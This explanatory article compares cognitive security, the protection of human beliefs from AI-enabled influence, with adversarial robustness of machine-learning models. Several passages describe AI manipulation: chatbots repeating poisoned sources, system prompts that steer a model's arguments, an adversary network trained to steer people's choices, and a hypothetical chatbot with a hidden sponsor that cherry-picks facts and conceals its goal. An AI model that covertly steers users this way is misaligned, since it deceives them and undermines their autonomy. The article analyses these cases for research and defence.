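# Cognitive security: protecting human belief from AI-enabled influence, compared with making models robust

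## What cognitive security and model robustness mean

Cognitive security is the protection of people's beliefs, reasoning and decisions from hostile or harmful influence. That influence may come from a government, a fraudster, an advertiser or a chatbot whose makers intended no harm, and AI increasingly writes or delivers it. Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Computer-security researchers and military planners shaped the idea of cognitive security, while machine-learning engineers worked on robustness. People in both fields talk about attacks, vulnerabilities and defences, and some researchers hope that the methods will transfer too.

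### From cognitive hacking to cognitive security

On 25 August 2000, a 23-year-old man placed a false press release with Internet Wire, a distribution service in Los Angeles. According to the release, the server and storage company Emulex was about to restate its latest quarterly profit as a loss, had lost its chief executive and was under investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Business news services repeated the story without checking it. Emulex shares fell from $113 to $43, cutting the company's value by more than $2.5 billion, before trading halted an hour later. The price had nearly recovered by the close, but investors had already traded more than three million shares at prices distorted by the false story.

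The computers and networks had worked as their designers intended. Cybenko, Giani and Thompson used the case in *Cognitive Hacking* (2003), and in a magazine article of the same name a year earlier, to define a class of attack that succeeds only if it changes what people perceive and then what they do. Security engineers had worked from a list of three dangers to information in a computer: someone could disclose, alter or withhold it without permission. Someone can publish a lie through an ordinary channel without doing any of these. In 1994, Martin Libicki had already distinguished "semantic" attacks, which mislead systems and their users, from physical attacks and attacks on code, according to the literature review *Cognitive Hacking and the Evolution of Semantic Attacks* (2026).

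Rand Waltzman of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, made "cognitive security" a familiar term in national security circles. Waltzman (2017), in *The Weaponization of Information*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, called for a national centre devoted to it. He argued that computer security dealt with tricking a few individuals as a way into a machine, whereas the new field would study and measure influence on large publics as an end in itself. In one of his examples, which needed no technical skill, somebody in India in 2013 posted a video of two men being beaten to death, with a caption that falsely identified the victims as Hindus and the mob as Muslims. The killing had not happened in India, but it took 13,000 troops to put down the violence that followed. Waltzman also described how an attacker might divide a population into communities, find the most susceptible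 people in each, push a tailored story and adjust it in real time. The technology of 2017 could support every step, but people still had to apply the psychology by hand, and he expected that part to be automated next.

Armed forces approached the subject from the attacker's side. NATO's Allied Command Transformation, which prepares the alliance for future conflicts, developed the concept of "cognitive warfare", which means exploiting human cognition to distort perception, disrupt decisions and influence behaviour. *The Brain Is Both the Target and the Weapon* (Krewson, 2025) quotes the admiral who heads the command calling cognitive warfare "the defining security challenge of our time". *Smoke and Mirrors* (Catena, Ditrych and Kovalčíková, 2025), a brief from the EU Institute for Security Studies, treats cognitive security as the defensive extension of this concept. It shifts attention from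 the enemy's tactics to the weaknesses in perception and judgement that let those tactics work.

The military term "cognitive warfare" is still loosely defined. Rushing, Hersch and Xu (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare*, write that researchers define it inconsistently and struggle to evaluate it. According to Robert Green's *Cognitive Warfare Runs on Data* (2026) in Small Wars Journal, the US Congress required the Pentagon to produce a definition by 31 March 2026, but none had appeared in public when he wrote. Accounts also differ on the attacker's goal. According to Bentivoglio (2026), in *Guerra cognitiva, il nuovo rapporto Nato sulle minacce alla capacità decisionale*, an article on a report by NATO's Chief Scientist, an attacker need not persuade a society of a rival story if uncertainty and distrust make reliable information hard to tell from manipulation. On that view, an attack could succeed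 without the population adopting any new false belief.

### Where the definitions differ

By the time AI researchers took up the term "cognitive security", it had several meanings. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a proposed tax, and it replies with five true facts in favour of the tax and leaves out everything against it. Whether that reply breaches the person's cognitive security depends on the definition.

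After reviewing military, academic and organisational usage, Ask and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Security*, defined the term as "trusted boundaries protecting cognitive assets against all forms of unauthorized influence or access". The idea of unauthorized access comes from computing, where an administrator decides who may read or change a file. A mind has no such list of permissions, so it is harder to tell which influence is unauthorized. The person who asked about the tax authorised an answer, and presumably not a slanted one, but the definition does not establish whether a slanted answer would count as unauthorized.

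Some AI safety researchers instead define cognitive security as people's ability to keep control over their own beliefs and actions. This covers deception, but also blackmail, which can take away people's control over what they do, and long involvement with a chatbot, which can weaken someone's grip on reality. Nobody has complete control over their beliefs, though, because parents, friends, newspapers and advertisements all shape them, and most people benefit from having others argue with them. Control therefore has to mean something like a fair share of influence over oneself. A chatbot user who can still look up the other side of an argument probably keeps that share.

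Yin and Heng, co-directors of Stanford University's Cognitive Security Task Force, define cognitive security in *Rethinking Cognitive Security in the Age of Generative AI* as protection against unauthorised access to, and hazardous influence over, cognitive processes such as perception, reasoning and judgement. They distinguish a thought from the process that produced it. A leaflet may change what someone thinks about one tax, while an assistant that the same person consults every day may change how that person weighs evidence about anything. Yin and Heng consider attacks on the process very hard to detect, because victims would have to notice them using the faculties under attack. A single slanted answer hardly counts as hazardous on this definition, though a year of them might. *Position: AI Development Should Prioritize Cognitive Security*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference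 ICLR, also starts from the phrase "hazardous influence" and proposes attacks, defences and metrics for studying it.

Writers also disagree about whether security is all or nothing. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy takes the absolute view. Its *Enhancing Cognitive Security and Societal Resilience to Counter Cognitive Warfare* describes a condition in which malign influence is "incapable of altering human cognition". It is hard to see how any population could meet that standard, or how anyone could show that it had. Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field's definitions in *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* and found that they had little connection to anything measurable.

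A later paper by the same group, *Behavioral Outcomes of Human Cognitive Security within an Integrative Modeling Framework* (Allred, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), defines cognitive security as the degree to which people use "constructive, veridical information" over other information to reach judgements and decisions in line with the truth. The group added "constructive" to exclude true statements that someone has arranged to mislead, so the five facts about the tax would count as a threat if the slant was deliberate. The definition is also useful for judging defences, because a person who believes nothing scores badly on it. Ignoring good information lowers security just as accepting bad information does.

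Some researchers also use "cognitive security" to cover machines. Ask and colleagues count AI systems among their cognitive assets. *Cognitive Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists seven weaknesses in how language models reason, then takes a protective routine first taught to people and tries it on the models. Titles are a poor guide to which sense is meant. *CogSLLaM*, by Mator, Johnson and colleagues, is subtitled "Cognitive Security for Large Language Models" but starts from the people who rely on such models. Keeping a model's reasoning sound belongs to adversarial robustness, and the term "cognitive security" is more useful if it applies only to people.

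### Adversarial examples and language models

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture as a list of numbers and outputs a label. Suppose one labels a photograph "panda" with 99 per cent confidence. Someone then changes every pixel by an amount too small for a person to see, and the label becomes "gibbon". Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. A photograph 224 pixels square, with three colour values for each pixel, gives the classifier 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1. A very simple classifier might multiply each number by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and add the results to get a score for "panda". An attacker who knows the weights lowers each colour value by 0.007 where the weight is positive and raises it by 0.007 where the weight is negative. Each change takes only 0.00007 off the score, but together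 they take off about 10.5. If the score is the natural logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a panda, confidence drops from 99 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.03.

Real classifiers are far more complicated, but they too can do well under a lot of accidental noise and still fail under tiny changes that someone has chosen. Robustness therefore concerns the worst input an attacker can find within stated limits, and a model's average accuracy is a poor measure of it.

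Research on AI persuasion mostly involves a different kind of model, the large language model. This is a neural network that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, after which it can answer questions and hold a conversation. In post-training, developers train the model further on examples, ratings or automatic scores until it behaves as they want, for instance as a helpful assistant that declines certain requests. A company that builds a product on the model usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user normally does not see. Both post-training and system prompts give the people who control them a way to influence what users read. One line in a system prompt can direct a model to argue for the tax in every conversation, and post-training can make the model better at arguing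 or less inclined to argue.

Any text that reaches a language model, whether from a user or a web page, might lead it to break its instructions, so engineers cannot guard only against alterations too small to see. Such a failure of robustness can also become a failure of cognitive security. In source poisoning, for example, someone publishes false articles so that chatbots absorb and repeat them, tampering with the models' input to change what users believe.

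### How experiments measure a change of mind

Researchers test whether a chatbot changes minds by running randomised experiments, in which chance decides who receives which treatment. In an experiment with 2,000 people, for example, half might talk with a chatbot that argues for a tax, while the other half, the control group, talk with it about gardening. Because chance made the groups, they should be alike on average in politics, age and everything else, so researchers can attribute a later difference between them to the conversation. The UK AI Security Institute's dozens of studies of AI influence have had more than 80,000 participants, according to its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026).

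Everyone in the example marks their support for the tax on a scale from 0 to 100. Before the conversations, both groups average 48. Afterwards, the people who heard the chatbot's argument average 56 and the control group averages 50. The first group rose by 8 points, but the control group rose by 2 without hearing any argument, perhaps because of that day's news. The persuasive effect is the 6-point difference between the groups at the end.

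Researchers usually call these percentage points, which are steps on a scale of a hundred. Per cent can also mean a proportion of the starting value, so 56 is 6 points above 50 but 12 per cent above it. *Cognitive Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence* cites a randomised trial with 151 participants in which a short lesson improved people's cognitive security by 7.9 per cent. That figure could mean either, so a starting score of 60 would rise to 67.9 if it meant points and to 64.7 if it meant a proportion.

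The other common unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. When answers follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the average. If the standard deviation in the tax experiment is 25 points, the 6-point effect is 6 divided by 25, or 0.24 standard deviations. Researchers can use this unit to compare studies that used different scales. If 100 members of the control group were lined up from least to most supportive, an effect of 0.24 would place the average person who heard the argument level with about the 59th. The unit can mislead because it also depends on how much people's answers vary. If the standard deviation were only 12 points, the same 6-point shift would be reported as 0.5, about twice as large.

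An average also doesn't show who moved. An average shift of six points could mean that everyone shifted by 6, or that one person in ten shifted by 60 and the rest didn't change. The average might be enough for a campaign manager counting votes, but someone planning a defence needs to know whether a few people shifted a lot.

### Securing beliefs and securing outputs

Yin and Heng's task force has a research plan that treats cognitive security as an adversarial robustness problem. Researchers would judge attacks and defences by conversion, persistence, dependence and provenance. The approach is appealing because robustness engineers define what an attacker may do, search for the worst case and count the failures. Vincent Ginis, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, has suggested a similar approach from software security, a shared registry of manipulation techniques modelled on databases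 of known software flaws.

Ginis also explains why ideas borrowed from computer security may not fully apply to minds. Exploiting a mind is much harder to define than exploiting a program, because persuasion can be legitimate, and people may never notice that they have been exploited. Human attention, unlike software, has no owners who will pay to protect it. Anyone can check a classifier's answer about the altered photograph, because it still shows a panda, but opinions about a tax have no such label. Work on making models robust is also unfinished. The US standards agency NIST presents a technical article by one of its researchers, Vassilev (2026), as mathematical support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. The question connecting the two subjects is whether anyone can secure a population's beliefs in the sense that engineers try to secure a model's outputs and, if only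 in part, which part.

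## What robustness engineering can and cannot lend to the protection of people

Engineers who secure a model's outputs try to minimize its average error after an attacker has altered every input in the most damaging way the rules permit. They can define this error exactly for an image classifier and estimate it. Someone protecting people would also have to define every term in the calculation, and some of those terms have no clear meaning for a person.

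### Worst-case error in a classifier

The number is

E [ max over δ in S of L( f(x + δ), y ) ]

Here x is a picture, written as a list of numbers, and y is its correct label. The attacker changes the picture by δ (delta), chosen from the set S of permitted changes. The classifier f labels the altered picture, and the loss L measures how wrong that label is. "Max" means that the attacker picks the change in S that makes the loss largest. E, the expectation, averages this largest loss over all the pictures the classifier might receive.

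If a wrong label counts as a loss of 1 and a right one as 0, a classifier that labels nine pictures out of ten correctly has an ordinary loss of 0.1. If an attacker can find permitted changes that make it mislabel three of those nine, its worst-case loss is 0.4. Its robust accuracy, the share of pictures still labelled correctly under attack, is then 60 per cent. Researchers call this a min-max problem because engineers train the classifier to minimise the loss that the attacker maximises.

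Engineers first choose S, the set of changes the attacker may make. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, researchers usually let the attacker move each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range, or about 3 per cent. They then attack the classifier using its gradient, which anyone who has the weights can calculate, and which shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. In adversarial training, engineers add the altered pictures to the training data with their correct labels, and make new ones as the classifier changes.

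RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four automated attacks. An ordinary classifier on its CIFAR-10 list labels 94.78 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, but none under attack. An adversarially trained model from 2018 labelled 44.04 per cent correctly under attack. The leading model in April 2026 labels 73.71 per cent correctly under attack, compared with 93.68 per cent of unaltered pictures. Its developers used 300 million extra synthetic images, and an attacker can still make it mislabel about one in five of the pictures it would otherwise get right.

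Making models robust also lowers their accuracy on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models on four RobustBench tests with models that had no such training. When the comparison model had exactly the same architecture, the robust models were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures, depending on the test. On ImageNet, a harder collection with a thousand categories, the 30 listed models average 73.12 per cent accuracy on unaltered pictures and 46.69 per cent under attack, even though the attacker may make changes only half as large.

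Testing a classifier with attacks can reveal failures but can't rule them out, because a cleverer attack might succeed. Some engineers therefore look for a mathematical guarantee, called a certificate. The simple panda classifier described earlier has one. Changing each colour value by up to 0.007 can lower its score by at most about 10.5, so a picture that scores 12 will still be classified as a panda after any change within that limit. In a deep network, engineers have to follow the range of possible values through every layer, and the range tends to become too wide to guarantee anything. Training a network to keep the range narrow takes a lot of computation. One certified classifier on RobustBench is proven to be correct under attack for 32.24 per cent of pictures, but it labels only 44.73 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly.

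Most defences have no certificate and rely on testing, which a defence can pass without making the classifier robust. It may scramble the gradient so that the usual attacks fail, while the classifier remains just as fragile. Engineers therefore use adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence. RobustBench invites these so that developers don't simply build defences to suit AutoAttack, its standard set of attacks. Attacks beyond that set cut one classifier's robust accuracy from 18.50 to 7.40 per cent and another's from 71.28 to 64.20. A third, which had ranked first with 75.28 per cent, fell to 73.10.

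All these scores also depend on the choice of S. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes tests of ten RobustBench classifiers under several kinds of limit, including limits on the total change to a picture and on the change to any one value. The wider tests exposed failures that the single-limit test had missed. Even in the field's best-understood problem, then, "robust" means robust to a stated set of changes, judged by known attacks.

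### Putting a person in the formula

Now let f be a person. The input x is what the person would ordinarily have seen and heard, δ is whatever an attacker adds, removes or rearranges, and y is the belief or decision the person ought to reach.

| Term | Image classifier | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Correct output, y | A known label | Clear for some facts and payments, disputed for most opinions |
| Permitted changes, S | A small limit on each colour value | Any speech, including true statements, omissions and timing |
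| The system, f | Fixed weights that engineers can copy and reset | Someone who learns from each trial and has no copy |
| Search for the maximum | Gradients and unlimited attempts | Trials on many people, or a model of them |
| Average, E | One picture does not affect the next | People persuade and correct one another |
| Repair | Retrain once and replace every copy | Teach each person, who may refuse or forget |
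| Certificate | Possible for small changes | None |

The first difficulty is defining y, the correct answer, for people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) had to do this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, which tested whether altered pictures could fool human eyes. They point out that an adversarial example is an input designed to cause a mistake. If it meant an input on which a machine disagrees with people, nobody could make one for people. They treated the label a person gives the original picture with plenty of time as correct, and counted a hurried person's different answer to the altered picture as a mistake. They add that anyone who wants to fool people with unlimited time will need a better source of truth than human labels.

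Their solution carries over to some kinds of influence. A woman who sends her savings to a caller posing as her bank will usually agree that she made a mistake once she has checked, so her later judgement can serve as y. The solution works less well for the proposed tax. Two people could study the tax for a month and still disagree, and an influence that lasted the month would have shaped the judgement used to detect it. Allred and colleagues write that the field still lacks a clear account of what makes an individual or a team cognitively secure. Their own definition uses truth as the standard, which helps in assessing the tax's likely revenue but helps much less in assessing whether the tax is fair.

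S, the set of changes an attacker may make, is also hard to define. The limit of 8/255 works for images because everyone agrees that so small a change cannot turn one animal into another. Language has no such measure of distance. Adding the word "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, while an editor can rewrite a whole article without changing what it means. Security researchers have already met this problem in language models. They usually let the attacker send any text, which makes defences hard to compare.

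A deeper difference is that a classifier should always ignore δ, because the picture still shows a panda, whereas a person should often respond to added information. A good argument against the tax, for example, ought to change what someone believes about it. Someone who never responded to anything new would look perfectly robust but be unable to learn. Defenders of people therefore can't just minimise the response to added information. They first have to separate the additions that deserve a response from those that don't, which the formula assumes has already been done.

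*Position: Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems* (2025) considers people who make a series of decisions with advice from an AI. It introduces an attack that exploits the order of those decisions, and in its experiments the attack's effect depended on its timing. Corrupted advice may do more harm after a run of good advice has earned a person's trust, whereas a classifier that handles each picture separately would give the same answer to a corrupted picture at any point.

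Rushing and colleagues suggest borrowing from cybersecurity instead and defining an attack by the attacker's objectives and capabilities. They would judge the attack by whether it changes decisions, because many people may see a message that has no effect. This is less precise than a perturbation limit such as 8/255, but it lets a defender say which attacker a defence is for.

### Attacks built on stand-ins for people

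Nobody can calculate the gradient of a person's beliefs, but this protects people less than one might hope, because attackers often fool machine-learning models without access to their gradients. An altered image that fools one classifier often fools another whose weights the attacker has never seen, particularly if the attacker designed it to fool several classifiers at once.

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether such pictures would also fool people. They altered photographs to mislead ten classifiers, whose input they had blurred towards the edges to imitate the eye. In most of the experiment they changed colour values by at most 32 steps on the 255-step scale, which was enough to notice but too little to mislead someone with time to look. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of visual noise, and pressed a button for one of two labels, such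 as cat or dog. As a control, the researchers turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the picture, which altered the picture just as much but had almost no effect on the classifiers.

People made more mistakes with the altered pictures than with the controls. Among the 35 who judged cats and dogs, 22 were less accurate on the altered ones. In another part of the experiment, with slightly larger changes of up to 40 steps, neither label was right. For example, people might see an aeroplane that the researchers had altered towards "dog", and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the attacker's label more often than chance, though this preference was statistically detectable only in their faster responses. Damage to the picture might explain extra mistakes, but not a preference for one wrong answer.

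Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used smaller changes, of 2 to 16 steps. They showed people two almost identical versions of a picture side by side and asked, for example, which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. In all three main experiments, each with nearly 400 participants, people tended to choose the version that the attack had made more cat-like to the classifiers, but the effect was small. At 2 steps, in the experiment where each version had a different target, people's choices matched the attack 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A neural network not used to build the attack matched it 85.3 per cent of the time.

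People in that experiment could still tell an omelette from a cat. When asked to name what was in a picture, they made few errors, even at 16 steps. The attack swayed a choice between two options that were otherwise almost equal. Veerabadran and colleagues warn that a weak effect on each person could still be reliable across a population. They also warn that someone might use it to make a politician's photograph look more trustworthy, though they did not test whether this would work.

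Other researchers doubt that people and machines have much in common in how they see adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported that people could reliably predict the labels machines would give these images, including patterns that look like television static. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that the agreement was weak and varied widely from person to person and from image to image. Some of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour. When they controlled for which images and possible answers were used, agreement fell to near chance. Their criticism applies less directly to the side-by-side experiments, which compared two versions of the same picture. Still, both lines of work suggest that a picture built to fool a machine only slightly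 influences a person who can look at it properly.

A stand-in for a person works better when researchers build it from human behaviour. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to predict people's choices from their earlier choices and the results. They then trained a second network, the adversary, by trial and error on this simulated person, so it could practise for as long as they liked. Finally, they tested the adversary on real people in three tasks.

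In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two options, either of which might give a reward. The adversary controlled when each option would give one, but had to assign the same number of rewards to both. Even so, people chose the option it was steering them towards about 70 per cent of the time. In the second task, people had to press a key for one symbol and hold back for another, and they made roughly a quarter more mistakes when the adversary arranged the order of the symbols. The third task was an investment game with repeated exchanges of money. The researchers trained the adversary either to increase its own earnings or to even out the two players' earnings, and it succeeded at both.

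Of the experiments described here, this comes closest to the engineer's procedure. The researchers could not copy a person exactly, but a rough copy was enough to develop an attack that worked on real people. But the tasks suited the method unusually well. People had only a few possible responses, the adversary controlled the rewards or the sequence, and a short history predicted what people would do next. Someone's opinion of a tax has a much longer history, and no attacker controls everything that person hears about it.

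An attacker with a large audience may not need a model. If 10 per cent of people respond to one message and 11 per cent to another, showing each to about 15,000 people will usually reveal which is better. An audience of a million allows about thirty such comparisons. This search is slower than following a gradient, but it doesn't require knowing why a message works.

### Why experiments on people miss the worst case

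Defenders can run trials too, but they cannot measure the quantity in the formula. An engineer can attack a classifier a thousand times with versions of the same picture, because the classifier returns to the same state after each attempt. Once a person has heard one argument for the tax, nobody can find out how that person would have responded if they had heard a different one first. Experimenters therefore give different messages to different groups and compare the averages.

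If each of two messages would win over a different ten people out of the same hundred, an experiment on either would find an effect of 10 percentage points. An attacker who knew which message to send to whom would win over twenty people. Experiments of this kind find the message with the largest average effect, but robustness concerns the average effect when each person receives the message that works best on them. That average is never smaller and may be much larger. How close a real attacker comes to it depends on how well they can predict who will respond to which message.

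The order of trials also matters. Huang and Zhu (2023), in *An Introduction of System-Scientific Approaches to Cognitive Security*, treat a person as a system with feedback, in which behaviour changes what the person meets next and memory changes how they handle it. One example is phishing, where a fraudulent message tricks someone into giving away a password or other secret. People are more likely to fall for phishing when it is rare, so an attacker can gain by sending fewer messages. A defender who tested employees with a fake message every morning might find them careful but learn little about how they would respond after a year with few phishing messages.

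Huang and Zhu also describe how attackers who have gained an employee's trust can ask that person to forward a message to a colleague, who will be less suspicious of it. The average in the formula leaves out this spread, because mislabelling one panda does not make the next picture harder to classify. In a population, spread can matter a great deal. If each convinced person convinces half a person on average, ten initial converts eventually become twenty. Contact between people can also help the defence, since a friend who has seen through a story may stop it from going further. An experiment that tests people alone at their screens measures neither effect.

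No one can issue a certificate of robustness for a person, either. The proof for the panda classifier needed a limit on the change to the input and an exact description of how the score responds, and neither exists for people. Even for AI systems, NIST takes Vassilev's proof as a reason to keep monitoring and updating them, which is a more modest aim than certifying them once. Defenders of people can also monitor, but updating is harder. An engineer can retrain a classifier overnight and replace every copy, but people have to learn a lesson individually, and governments should not retrain adults who haven't agreed to it.

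### Cognitive security as a robustness problem

*Position: AI Development Should Prioritize Cognitive Security* nevertheless attempts to apply the engineer's method to protecting people. The Cognitive Security Task Force's *Events* page lists it for a workshop on AI agents at the ICLR conference in Rio de Janeiro on 26 April 2026. The paper argues that research on AI's cognitive effects is scattered and lacks a common framework. It sorts the ways current generative AI can influence people, then proposes attacks and defences that researchers could use to make threat models precise, find vulnerabilities and evaluate countermeasures. It also proposes metrics for the effects on people.

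Yin and Heng's summary of the paper lists its four metrics without defining them. The metrics' names suggest that conversion is how many people an influence changes and persistence is how long the change lasts. Dependence would be how much people come to rely on the system that influences them, and provenance would be whether anyone can trace the influence to its source.

On that reading, the list improves on the formula by including how long an error lasts and whether the target keeps returning to the attacker. Robustness engineers have had no reason to measure either, because a classifier handles each input separately, but both matter for someone who consults the same chatbot every day. Persistence also distinguishes a lasting change of mind from an answer given to please an experimenter.

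Conversion, persistence and dependence measure the size of an effect, though, not whether it is harmful. A doctor who persuades a patient to give up smoking for good would score highly on the first two, and a patient may reasonably depend on a good doctor. Provenance comes closer to a test of right and wrong, because a message with a false name on it is deceptive whatever its topic. It would still miss an openly labelled chatbot that gave the five one-sided facts about the tax. A defender can use the metrics to measure how strong an influence is once somebody has decided that it counts as an attack.

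Robustness engineers' habits transfer to protecting people better than their formula does. Engineers specify which attacks a defence is meant to withstand. An experiment could refute the claim that a course reduces the share of pensioners who would pay a caller posing as their bank, but not the vaguer claim that it makes people resistant to manipulation. Engineers also test a defence against attackers who know how it works. This may matter even more with people, since scammers can read the same public advice as their victims.

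Bunzel's complaint about missing baselines also applies to defences of people. If a paper reports only how well a robust model performs, readers can't tell how much performance was lost in making it robust. A training course may also make people stop believing accurate news, and nobody will notice unless someone checks. Huang and Zhu make a similar point about security in general: false alarms interrupt useful work, and procedures take effort to follow. Evaluations of a defence should report how people respond to both hostile and honest messages.

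The full method works best where a task has a correct answer and the defender controls what people see. Huang and Zhu's main example is the analyst who watches for intrusions into a computer network. In April 2011, Sony's security staff were busy with a flood of traffic aimed at its systems and overlooked the theft of personal details of 77 million PlayStation Network customers. An attacker can deliberately create the same overload with false alarms. Each alarm is either real or false, so there is a correct answer, y, and researchers can replay the same alarms to many analysts. They can then redesign the screen, for example to make some alarms less prominent when an analyst has too many to handle, and test it again.

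Elsayed and colleagues wrote that if brains share the weaknesses of classifiers, security researchers should perhaps put less effort into making models robust and more into building systems that stay secure even when some of their parts are not. Huang and Zhu take a similar position on people. They consider some cognitive attacks impossible or impractical to resist, and note that a defender need only interrupt the sequence of events somewhere between the first message and the damage. A bank that holds a large payment to a new recipient for a day can protect a customer whom a fraudster has already convinced. Nobody can put a comparable hold on an opinion about a tax, and few people would want a government to have that power.

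## Deciding which influence counts as an attack

Defenders can't stop everything that changes minds, because people have to go on learning, so they must first decide which influences to stop. A chatbot can change minds by talking people out of a conspiracy theory or into one. A useful rule therefore has to consider how an influence works or what damage it does.

### Persuasion and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" for any influence on beliefs or actions that a person could in theory resist. It distinguishes rational persuasion, which gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, from manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. An economist who shows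 a voter the projected revenue from a tax is using rational persuasion. A campaigner who says that all the voter's neighbours support the tax, without knowing whether they do, is manipulating the voter.

Legitimate persuasion and manipulation can both appeal to emotion. A smoker's fear of lung cancer is a reasonable response to the evidence, but exaggerating a minor danger to frighten people is manipulation. Many conversations contain both. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames clients about their bodies, and they concede that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice".

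They also distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to decide for themselves, and in their view manipulation always causes some, even if it fails or leads to a good result. Outcome harm is damage that follows from the changed belief or action. Rational persuasion can cause outcome harm too. For example, someone might have good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal but not know that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

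Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, turned this distinction into two measurements. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, and efficacy is how much people change after talking to it. In their experiments, propensity did not consistently predict efficacy, so a defender can't use a count of manipulative phrases to estimate the damage.

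### Deception, coercion and nudging

Deception means causing false beliefs, and both groups treat it as a special case of manipulation. A true statement can deceive if it leaves a false impression. Manipulation can also happen without deception, as when a fundraiser plays on a widower's loneliness without giving him any false beliefs.

Coercion works through threats or other incentives too strong to refuse. A blackmail victim may understand the situation perfectly and pay because every alternative is worse, so lessons in weighing evidence would not help. But the boundary between coercion and manipulation is not always clear. El-Sayed and colleagues set physical coercion aside but list verbal threats among manipulative strategies, such as a chatbot's threat to end the conversation unless the user complies.

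Nudging changes how options are arranged without removing any of them, for example by enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish it from manipulation, but El-Sayed and colleagues consider some arrangements manipulative, particularly those that distract people from the most relevant information. Something has to come first on any list, so a defender can't treat arrangement in itself as an attack.

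EU lawmakers combined several of these terms in the AI Act. In Recital 29 of its preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they described techniques that deceive people "by nudging them into decisions".

### Significant harm in Article 5

The Act's own prohibition, Article 5(1)(a), depends on the outcome as well as the process. It applies only when someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must have the aim or effect of seriously impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

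The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* describe significant harm as a serious effect on physical or psychological health, or on financial or economic interests. The guidelines don't bind courts, according to the Commission's February 2025 notice of their publication. One of their examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. The Commission places it outside the prohibition because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit is larger. Under a process-based definition, the same chatbot does some wrong by working below its users' awareness, although the benefit might outweigh that wrong.

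The Commission argues for a narrow reading of Article 5 because the penalties are severe. A company that breaks it risks a fine of €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the high threshold leaves out small effects on many people. If a chatbot made a million voters one point more favourable to a tax, probably none of them would suffer a serious loss. The Commission considers how many people are affected when it judges how serious a harm is, yet it still expects the effect on individuals to be significant. Akbulut and colleagues warn that slight harm to each person may add up to large harm to a society.

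A test based on harm is also hard to apply before anyone has been hurt. Developers can read a model's replies before release, but outcomes mostly appear afterwards. Researchers can't ethically cause significant harm to volunteers, so they can't directly reproduce what Article 5 prohibits in an experiment. Regulators haven't clarified the threshold through cases either. About a year after the prohibition took effect in February 2025, no authority had announced any action under it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

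Process-based definitions have the opposite weakness. They don't cover honest persuasion that ends badly, and they cover so much ordinary behaviour that they group the fitness coach with a fraudster. A defender who relied on them alone would classify far too much influence as an attack.

### A chatbot with a hidden sponsor

Suppose an industry association would profit from a proposed tax and pays a chatbot's developer to support it. The developer adds a line to the system prompt telling the model to give true facts that support the tax, leave out any against it and never mention the association. A voter asks about the tax and gets five accurate facts in its favour.

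Under the 2024 definitions, this reply fits both categories. It provides relevant facts, as rational persuasion does. But El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the mechanisms of persuasion that can cause process harm, and a one-sided selection arguably misrepresents the evidence.

Akbulut and colleagues count persuasion as rational only if its goals are transparent, so the sponsored reply does not qualify. But their measurements would probably miss it. The reply could score zero on the eight manipulative cues they counted, which include appeals to guilt and false urgency but not cherry-picking or hidden goals. In one of their test conditions, which was close to this case, the model had a covert goal and was instructed not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

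*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them, which makes the case simple. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) treats whether an influence is manipulation and whether it is wrong as separate questions. The concealed sponsor counts towards manipulation, but whether the influence is wrong depends on other factors, such as whom it benefits, how vulnerable the user is and whether the user can undo the decision. If the sponsor were a health charity and the tax were on cigarettes, the aim would be just as hidden but the moral judgement might be milder.

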